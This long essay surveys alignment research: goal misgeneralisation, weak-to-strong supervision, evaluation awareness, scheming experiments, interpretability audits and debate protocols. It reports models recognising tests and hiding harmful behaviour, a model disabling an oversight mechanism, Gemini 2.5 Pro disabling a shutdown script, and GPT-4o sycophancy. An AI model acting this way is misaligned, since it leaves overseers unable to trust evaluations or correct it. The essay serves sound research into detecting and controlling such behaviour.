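*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; published at ICML 2022) restated part of the problem in terms of behaviour. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still acts capably in a new environment but gets little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained for.

Their main experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they had not seen in training. The character starts on the left, dodges obstacles and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

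An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper that repeated the experiment, reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent got the coin in most levels, so the evidence that it learned the wrong goal is that it barely beat the baseline.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to find out what the agent was pursuing, and found that its two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. The agent had an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

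The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule d with no goal. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over all the candidates:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is how plausible each candidate was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to an agent that reliably went to the wrong square, and about 7% to one that simply broke down. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to guess at a likely goal and test it.

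Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it.

### What the new term kept and dropped

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system. Their definition adds that the system must be able to do the intended task in the new setting, and explicitly does not require it to have an internal goal. In one test, they gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which it had to ask for each value before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

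The term "goal misgeneralisation" still reflects the 2019 paper's central claim, that a correct training objective doesn't guarantee the right goal, but it doesn't require the model to perform an internal search. Langosco and colleagues say their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", and Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimisation as one type of goal misgeneralisation.

The change made experiments possible, but it also drew attention away from deception. Shah and colleagues discuss a deceptive model only as a hypothetical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* classes deceptive alignment as a special case of goal misgeneralisation, yet under Langosco's definition a deceptive system would not count as a case until it started to get low reward. The remedy of more varied training doesn't easily carry over to deception either. Moving the coin works because the designers know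 that its position matters, but a system that behaves well whenever it might be caught would also behave well in more varied training.

Neither paper shows how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. They also could not decide whether InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store was an example. The model might have learned to be informative and wrongly applied that here, or the contractors might have rewarded such answers during training. In CoinRun the reward is known exactly, but in a commercial language model it can be hard to tell an inner alignment failure from an outer one.

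### Weak-to-strong generalisation

OpenAI started from a different worry, that people will have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge. Theorists had asked how to get such a system to report what it knows, when it could instead learn to say what its human supervisors would say. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) put the problem into machine learning terms by replacing the human supervisor with a small model and the superhuman system with a larger one.

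They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copies every mistake also scores 60%, so its PGR is 0. A student that scores 75% has a PGR of 15/30, or 0.5, even though its labels were only 60% accurate. This is possible because the large model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to identify the task.

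When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

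Results were worse on other tasks. In chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors gave a PGR close to zero, though training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students recovered only about 10% of the gap. RLHF depends on this task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

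Burns and colleagues acknowledged limits to the comparison. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, so they may copy their supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like those in the tests, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Measuring the ceiling requires correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human ability. They called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them.

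Machine learning researchers took up the problem, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later work adopted the same procedure. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found on an image task that the PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened, which is discouraging for superhuman systems. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved bounds on the student's errors and traced the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. These papers study learning from bad labels. They provide little evidence about deception, because nothing in the original experiments gave the student a reason to mislead its supervisor.

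### Ngo's case against translation

Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, argues that machine learning and alignment researchers used different basic concepts, and that the alignment researchers' concepts turned out to describe language models better. For example, he says machine learning researchers used to assume that people set an AI's goal by writing a reward function, so the idea of telling it what to do made little sense to them. They also had no concept of situational awareness, a system's ability to use the fact that it is an AI model in training or testing. Both ideas are now commonplace, but Ngo thinks most of these researchers adopted them without working out why a model follows instructions or how it becomes aware of its situation.

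Ngo says earlier attempts to translate alignment concepts into machine learning terms were slow and unrewarding. In his account, machine learning researchers raised objections that seemed petty to the alignment side, sometimes because they wanted reasons to dismiss the ideas. Those who accepted an idea often failed to follow through on its consequences, partly because doing so would have affected their careers. Ngo thinks weak-to-strong generalisation was unpromising from the start because it stayed within machine learning's concepts, and says he criticised it inside OpenAI at the time.

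Ngo also criticises his own paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), which used findings from deep learning to argue that AGI trained with RLHF would probably learn misaligned goals. He now values the paper much less and wishes he had paid less attention to how machine learning researchers think. He says Open Philanthropy, which wanted safety research to be close to machine learning, made a significant mistake by pushing others to engage with machine learning researchers' concepts. He argues that early ideas can suffer if they are criticised too soon.

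Leo Gao, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, partly agreed in the comments. His impression was that the project put alignment into machine learning terms so that more researchers could contribute, but he said this "didn't pan out". Since others did publish on the problem, he presumably meant that their work did not help much with alignment.

### Were the original concepts clearer?

Ngo objects that the term "goal misgeneralisation" implies there is a correct way to generalise, when the real difficulty is that "correct" has no clear meaning. One of Langosco's experiments supports him. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of cases. This is a mistake only if the designers cared more about shape than colour, and nothing in the training settled that. People will often be in the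 same position with advanced AI, because they haven't decided what they want in every new situation.

But the original theory already had the same difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues define a robustly aligned system as one whose objective agrees with the training objective in new situations too. This definition also assumes that the training objective has a clear meaning in those situations. They admit in a footnote that they don't know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. The translation removed that assumption, which was an improvement.

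Ngo's record of successes is also selective. He lists mesa-optimisers among the outsiders' concepts, but not as one of the two that he says won. He notes that training models to follow instructions brought in the idea of a persona, a character the model adopts, which came from neither community. Gao dismissed the research on personas as unfalsifiable. Another commenter replied that it had helped guide studies of how language models generalise. A third said that Anthropic's recent work on personas was largely an attempt to make the idea convincing to sceptical AI companies, which would make it another example of translation.

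The objections Ngo found petty are also hard to separate from the precision he credits machine learning researchers with bringing to alignment. He offers no example of what the alignment community would have achieved by paying those researchers less attention. MIRI mostly took that approach, and it never produced a theory that developers could use.

### Measuring situational awareness

Ngo is less sure about "out-of-context reasoning", a term from Owain Evans's group, because it seems to have led to useful experiments. *Taken out of context* (2023) proposed it as a measurable building block of situational awareness. A model reasons out of context when it uses facts from its training documents to answer a prompt that refers to them only indirectly. For example, a model that read about a safety test during training might later recognise the test from its questions. According to *Probing and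 Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), later researchers built on this work by testing whether models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use.

Models can, to a considerable extent, tell tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its output was meant for a user or an evaluator. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

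The measurement is fragile, though. All the models found real conversations with Claude more natural than those with GPT or Gemini. The identity of the model in the real conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Questions chosen for one model could also understate another's ability. Li and colleagues warn that such choices can matter more than the differences between models.

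The benchmark by Li and colleagues measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. They leave out whether it would think of this unprompted and act on it, which is closer to what alignment researchers fear, because methods for measuring that are still immature. They do cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its behaviour on safety-related tasks.

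Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test. The strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did contain one, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal, three of the models mentioned testing more. The internal signal and the written answers are therefore connected, but a safety team that only reads a model's answers could miss most of the signal.

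Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a new model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. The concept can now be measured well enough to affect how people assess AI systems, even though its measures disagree.

### Scheming and signing apes

Ngo thinks much of the alignment community now relies on concepts too vague for clear thought, as machine learning did in the 2010s. One of his examples is "scheming", which usually means an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.

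Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had already made a similar criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but rarely checked how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, recorded Nim's sessions and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs.

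Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in experiments on scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism, but it could have been following the instruction. Because they take the risk seriously, Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions, clearer theories and less language that attributes human motives to models. Their requests are an example of the outside pressure for precision that Ngo says was useful.

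One commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* objected that researchers don't treat scheming as all or nothing, and that they can't wait for a scientific account of honesty before running experiments. The commenter also worried that Ngo's division of the safety community into camps would polarise it. The history of ape language research partly supports the point about experiments. Terrace didn't need a complete theory of language to test whether Nim was signing at random to get food, but he needed a definite alternative explanation and a record of every sign.

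## Interpretability's move from blogs to conferences

Chris Olah, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors and a co-author of the 2016 agenda, hoped to change what machine learning reviewers rewarded rather than fit his research to it. He studied mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how a trained network computes its answers. Researchers compare it to recovering a program's readable source code from the raw instructions a computer runs.

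### How a model continues a pattern

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. At each position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer can read and add to. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones.

Suppose the text so far is A B A B A. The obvious next token is B, and researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism that produces it. One head records at each position which token came just before it, so both Bs are marked as preceded by A. At the last A, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the Bs by that mark and makes B a more likely output. The induction head matches whatever token it is given, so a model can use it to repeat a name that never appeared in its training data.

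Researchers can test such an account by switching off a head and checking whether the prediction fails. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, write that in the narrow technical sense an explanation is mechanistic only if it identifies causes inside the network. Some researchers also want the complete causal path from input to output. The induction-head account does not meet that standard, because it does not explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern or how attending to a token leads to predicting it.

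### Olah's plan for machine learning

Evan Hubinger, lead author of the mesa-optimisation paper, described Olah's reasons in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). He wrote it after long exchanges with Olah but warned that it was his own interpretation.

Auditing came first. Developers could inspect what a model had learned before releasing it, and start again if they found something dangerous. Olah's team at OpenAI practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance by making it label pictures of dogs and cats as rifles. Another then had to identify the change without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger added that auditing might not work on a model that was actively deceiving the interpretability tools.

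Developers could also use the tools during training to reward a model for how it reached an answer. Or they could train a model only to predict data and then read out what it had learned, without letting it act in the world. Olah called this "microscope AI" and thought it would probably lose out commercially to systems that act.

His largest ambition was for machine learning researchers to stop chasing benchmark scores by trial and error and design systems deliberately, from an understanding of why they work. A large part of the field would just catalogue what existing networks contain. He thought that once people had seen some networks explained, they would start to worry about not understanding the rest. He expected interpretability to appeal to researchers who could not afford to train large models, and he also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists.

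Olah accepted that this would probably speed up capabilities. He reasoned that it would do so only if deliberate design beat automated search, in which case the field would also gain a way of working that helps alignment. In practice, developers can gain the capabilities without adopting that way of working. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, a rival to the standard design of language models. The developers of these models did not have to work as Olah did, and most of the field still doesn't. Potts, who works at Stanford, reports that interpretability researchers are used to colleagues reacting with anything "from skepticism to dismissal".

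### Distill, the forums and the workshops

Olah founded Distill, an online journal with interactive diagrams, so that researchers could earn academic credit for explaining networks as well as for benchmark results. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), published there, made three claims: networks contain meaningful features, understandable circuits connect these features, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. In many image networks, his team found a circuit that detects left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combines the results.

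The journal Distill (2021) announced a hiatus in July 2021, after five years, because its editors were no longer sure that a journal was better than encouraging authors to publish their own work. Several researchers from the OpenAI project had moved to Anthropic, where they published their next reports on a series of web pages called Transformer Circuits.

Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic interpretability work appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community opposed publication because they feared it would advance capabilities. Many newcomers came from outside machine learning, drawn by arguments about existential risk. The MATS training programme became a main point of entry, and charities gave millions of dollars in grants. According to MATS, one trainee from its summer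 2024 group co-founded Decode Research, an interpretability organisation. Robert Wiblin, who interviews researchers for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years.

Papers then began to reach the main conferences. In 2024, for example, ICLR published one on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into separate concepts. ICML held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability the same year. A second workshop, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026.

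Because this community started outside the conferences, people without machine learning credentials could join, and funders who cared about existential risk could pay them, years before there was a workshop to submit to. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the community with making interpretability popular. But it was always closer to mainstream machine learning than MIRI was. Olah had worked at Google Brain before OpenAI, and his colleagues could study their employers' own models. Without that access, a group that avoided peer review might have been less successful.

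### Two communities with one subject

Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018, and their main conference added a track on the subject in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from this older community, trace the split to Olah's start in image recognition, where interpretability mostly meant highlighting the pixels that had influenced an answer. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from that method, and his approach was new in image recognition. His group turned to language models in 2021 without engaging the researchers who were already studying them with similar aims and methods.

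The newer interpretability community missed lessons that language researchers had already learned about probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the network seems to represent that property. But by 2019 language researchers had found that badly designed probes could appear to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, so a probe's success might come from the probe itself. They responded with better baselines and with experiments that altered the network. The newer community later took up probes and related tools, and had to answer many of the same criticisms. In 2023 one language researcher joked about "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

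Some earlier work also went uncredited. In activation patching, a researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. An influential guide to the new field by Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found it in work from 2020. The guide also classed the technique as mechanistic but the 2022 paper that used it as not mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the label had come to indicate who did the research more than how they did it. Since then, many older researchers have also adopted the label, partly because students and funders like it.

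Nobody deliberately excluded the older community. Its members were absent from the forums, often because they didn't know the newer community existed, and the newer community may have mistaken their absence for lack of interest. Nobody has measured how much work the two duplicated. Saphra and Wiegreffe rely on a history of the methods and on complaints that researchers posted online. They also say that the discovery of induction heads excited the older community and went beyond earlier work, which had described attention heads one at a time.

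Going to conferences did not immediately fix the problem, because the newcomers preferred general machine learning conferences to the natural language processing conferences, where the reviewers knew the earlier work. The two groups have since converged somewhat. For example, BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders and the turn to practical aims

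A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't read a network one neuron at a time. A sparse autoencoder approximates an internal vector x as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction that ideally corresponds to one concept, and fᵢ is how strongly that concept is present. Training improves the approximation while penalising large values of fᵢ, so nearly all of them are zero for any one input. A researcher can then inspect a short list of concepts instead of thousands of numbers.

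Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this tool. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they think they measured the wrong thing. They reduced the approximation error for a given number of active concepts, but could not say how small it had to be for the result to be reliable. They learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as testing their prediction that a classifier built from these concepts would handle unfamiliar data better, which turned out to be mostly false. The tool was still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

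The team has therefore given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on current models that measures progress, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests that earlier models had sometimes failed, but it was also much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, though the correction was only partial. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

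In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they told it that shutdown did, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

The new approach closely resembles ordinary machine learning in its use of measurable tasks and simple baselines. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from companies, non-profits and universities, had already criticised the field because few of its tools were in use on real systems and studies often lacked baselines. Nanda and colleagues published their argument for the change on a forum, and the reasons they give are slow progress towards the ambitious goal, methods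 that work poorly on today's large models, and the possibility that AGI is near. Conference reviewers therefore do not seem to have caused the change.

Academic machine learning may draw interpretability away from safety. In August 2025, Potts knew of no case in which interpretability had clearly made AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and instructions, as far as the public knows without examining any circuits. Potts suggested that the field "diversify away from AI safety" to win over sceptical colleagues, though he also wants serious long-term investment in interpretability for safety. The Sonnet 4.5 audit later that year partly answers his complaint about results, but his advice is still the clearest sign that a safety programme could lose its original purpose by seeking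 acceptance in machine learning.

Hendrycks welcomed DeepMind's change of direction and said the disappointment had been foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of the 2021 agenda because he doubted the mechanistic approach, and he blamed its long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around Olah. Conference reviewers might have questioned Olah's programme sooner, though they accepted many adversarial defences that did not work. Ngo raised the opposite worry, that researchers who choose projects by expected impact will miss the most important discoveries, since even Newton could not have predicted what mechanics would be used for. Nanda and colleagues accept that some people should keep doing curiosity-driven work, but think too many already prefer it.

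According to *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, has defended the ambitious goal of understanding networks from the bottom up. The organisers of the ICML 2026 workshop designed their programme around this dispute over the field's purpose, so the dispute has moved to conferences along with the field's papers.

### Words a model is ready to say

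In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for the concepts that a model represents internally and could put into words, even if it never does.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the model's vector h at layer ℓ affects its final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

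J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying h by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual step for turning its final layer into word scores gives a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because the same concept has different effects in different contexts. The idea of France might lead a model to say "Paris" in a question about capitals and "euro" in one about money, but averaging across many contexts leaves mostly a tendency to say "France".

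When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it just counted, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they suppressed all of these representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compare the set of representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available to consciousness, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

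The tool is useful for the audits Olah described in 2019. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had concealed. But researchers already knew the first model was misaligned, and the lens mainly picks up concepts that fit into a single token, so a list without alarming words is weak evidence that a model is safe.

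Anthropic released the report on its own Transformer Circuits pages and invited outside experts to comment. Dehaene and Naccache say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions. Inviting comments gave Anthropic some of the benefits of peer review, but Anthropic chose the commentators, and none of them could reject the report. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude without access to its internal values, although *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

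Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to train a model. They taught it to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. After this training, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Olah and his co-authors had once warned that a model trained to look good under an interpretability tool might learn to fool the people using the tool. But removing the representations of these words largely undid the improvement, so in this experiment, at least, they were affecting what the model did.

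## Alignment theory in universities and public programmes

When MIRI turned to policy in 2024, alignment theorists had no obvious equivalent of the machine learning conferences that accepted interpretability research. Some met at ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment that began in Berkeley that year. Vanessa Kosoy continued her programme in learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can infer from data. An agent that is part of the world can't hold an exact model of it, so in Kosoy's theory the agent keeps a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. The theory addresses a problem close to the first one on MIRI's 2014 agenda.

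Two small non-profits do theoretical work more closely tied to trained networks. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how networks learn. Many settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and the shape of the region they form affects which behaviours training tends to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, looks for mathematical explanations of what a network does. For instance, it tries to estimate a network's average output without running the network on a large sample of inputs.

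### A conjecture about coincidences

Scott Aaronson runs an alignment theory group at the University of Texas, with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving. He wants it to be a "theory consulting shop" that alignment researchers bring problems to. His *Theory and AI Alignment* describes one such problem, which Christiano posed.

Suppose a network takes 2n bits as input and produces n numbers, and call an output catastrophic if all n numbers are negative. If the network's parameters are random, each input has roughly a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing a catastrophic output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should produce one. For n = 10, that is about a thousand inputs out of a million. A network that never produced a catastrophic output would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something about its structure explained it. Christiano conjectured that there is always a short piece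 of evidence that distinguishes such a network from a random one with, say, 99% confidence. If he is right, inspectors might be able to confirm, without trying every input, that a network never does something terrible.

Aaronson suspects that some networks avoid catastrophe for reasons nobody could ever extract. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, have not proved or disproved this conjecture, but they worked out which networks it makes sense for. Some random networks give almost the same output whatever the input, so there is nothing to explain. In networks much wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs become unrelated only if the function that each neuron applies averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function meets this condition only after a suitable constant is subtracted from it.

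This is ordinary academic mathematics, and a student can do it without having a view on superintelligence. Aaronson admits that after several years he has only a collection of such problems and no systematic answer to how theorists can help. His best-known result in AI safety is a hidden watermark for text from language models. Google DeepMind uses a very similar method, but watermarking is more useful for catching students who cheat than for alignment.

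### Two provers and a weak judge

Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have long asked how a weak but trustworthy verifier can get the truth out of a powerful prover that may lie. AI debate has two provers with opposite interests and a human verifier.

Suppose Alice claims that White can win from some chess position. A judge can't check every continuation, but can let Alice choose White's moves and Bob choose Black's, then look only at the final position. If Alice is right and plays perfectly, Bob can't stop her. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited computing time could settle much harder problems through such a debate than alone. Their proof assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power.

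*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large software change, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one step, and eventually they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the rest.

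Real AI systems also have limited computing power, which can make a debate fail. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. The dishonest debater could win by making a complicated argument with a flaw that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and had no answer when asked where. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. If one step in a 100-step argument is false and the honest debater has to guess which, the chance of guessing right is 1%.

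A 2024 protocol avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in advance, which gave up most of the savings. In the 2025 version, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob only gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they debate it. If neither can find the flaw, Bob gives low probabilities, Alice can't show that any of them is wrong, and Bob wins. His task is like that of the reasoner in logical induction, who sets prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

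Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob wins on average without needing much more computing power than Alice. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly affect the conclusion. The protocol therefore rejects correct arguments that are unstable. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability badly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas, found and fixed the error. This is a good sign by Aaronson's test for a science, since the theory was exact enough for others to show that it was mistaken.

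### How sensitive an argument may be

The same three theorists and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind published a simpler protocol in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) lets Bob either pick a subclaim to dispute or object that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on a subject correctly support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are lies. Bob doesn't need to know which, because he can pick one of the 66 at random and have a 17 in 66 chance, about a quarter, of catching her. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported the claim, one lie could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object to such an argument, and then Alice loses.

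To measure sensitivity in general, give each subclaim i a weight wᵢ ≥ 0 so that, for every set S of subclaims whose reversal would overturn Alice's conclusion,

Σ wᵢ ≥ 1, summed over the subclaims in S.

The sensitivity ρ is the smallest possible total weight. In the first case, the smallest such sets contain 17 papers, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9. In the second, one paper is enough, so each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and ρ = 50. If Bob picks subclaim i with probability wᵢ/ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a lie.

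The debate continues on the subclaim Bob picked until it reaches one that a person can judge. With d levels, he catches a dishonest Alice with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, and about 300 repetitions would catch her 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ subclaims, or nearly a million.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question. The 2025 guarantee held only on average, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers to questions. Further progress therefore requires assumptions about how people judge.

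### What the theorems assume

Unlike highly reliable agent design, debate theory needs no account of what an agent is or how it should reason. It also differs from ordinary machine learning research because its results cover every strategy available to a debater with a given amount of computing power, not just the models tested.

But the theorems treat the person's answers as the standard of truth. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists systematic human error among the unsolved problems. AISI's researchers also expect most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, if the debaters misread the question at the start, no later evidence will help.

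A small error rate may also be less reassuring than it looks. A method that is right 99.9% of the time still fails 1,000 times in a million decisions. Learning theorists usually treat such failures as random, but UK AISI's alignment team pointed out that an advanced system might choose when to fail.

The proofs also don't show that training will produce debaters who play well. Experiments have given some evidence that debate helps weaker language models judge the answers of stronger ones, but Irving says that current models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges. He also told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. The new protocols solve the problem in theory for stable arguments, but nobody knows how many important arguments are stable.

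### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million to fund research of this kind, among other things. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight the year before at about $12 million, so this was a lot of new money for the field.

The organisers sorted their questions by academic discipline and chose areas that, according to UK AISI, safety researchers "currently underrate". They asked complexity theorists for better debate protocols and for ways to tell whether several pieces of evidence from an AI are independent. They asked learning theorists how training shapes what a model does in new situations. They asked economists, among other things, whether other models of limited rationality would change the results on debate. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment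 Conference*, Irving (2025) said that a core aim was to bring in experts who had never worked on safety.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000. Recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford team that wants to make the results of training more predictable. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, also received a grant. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.

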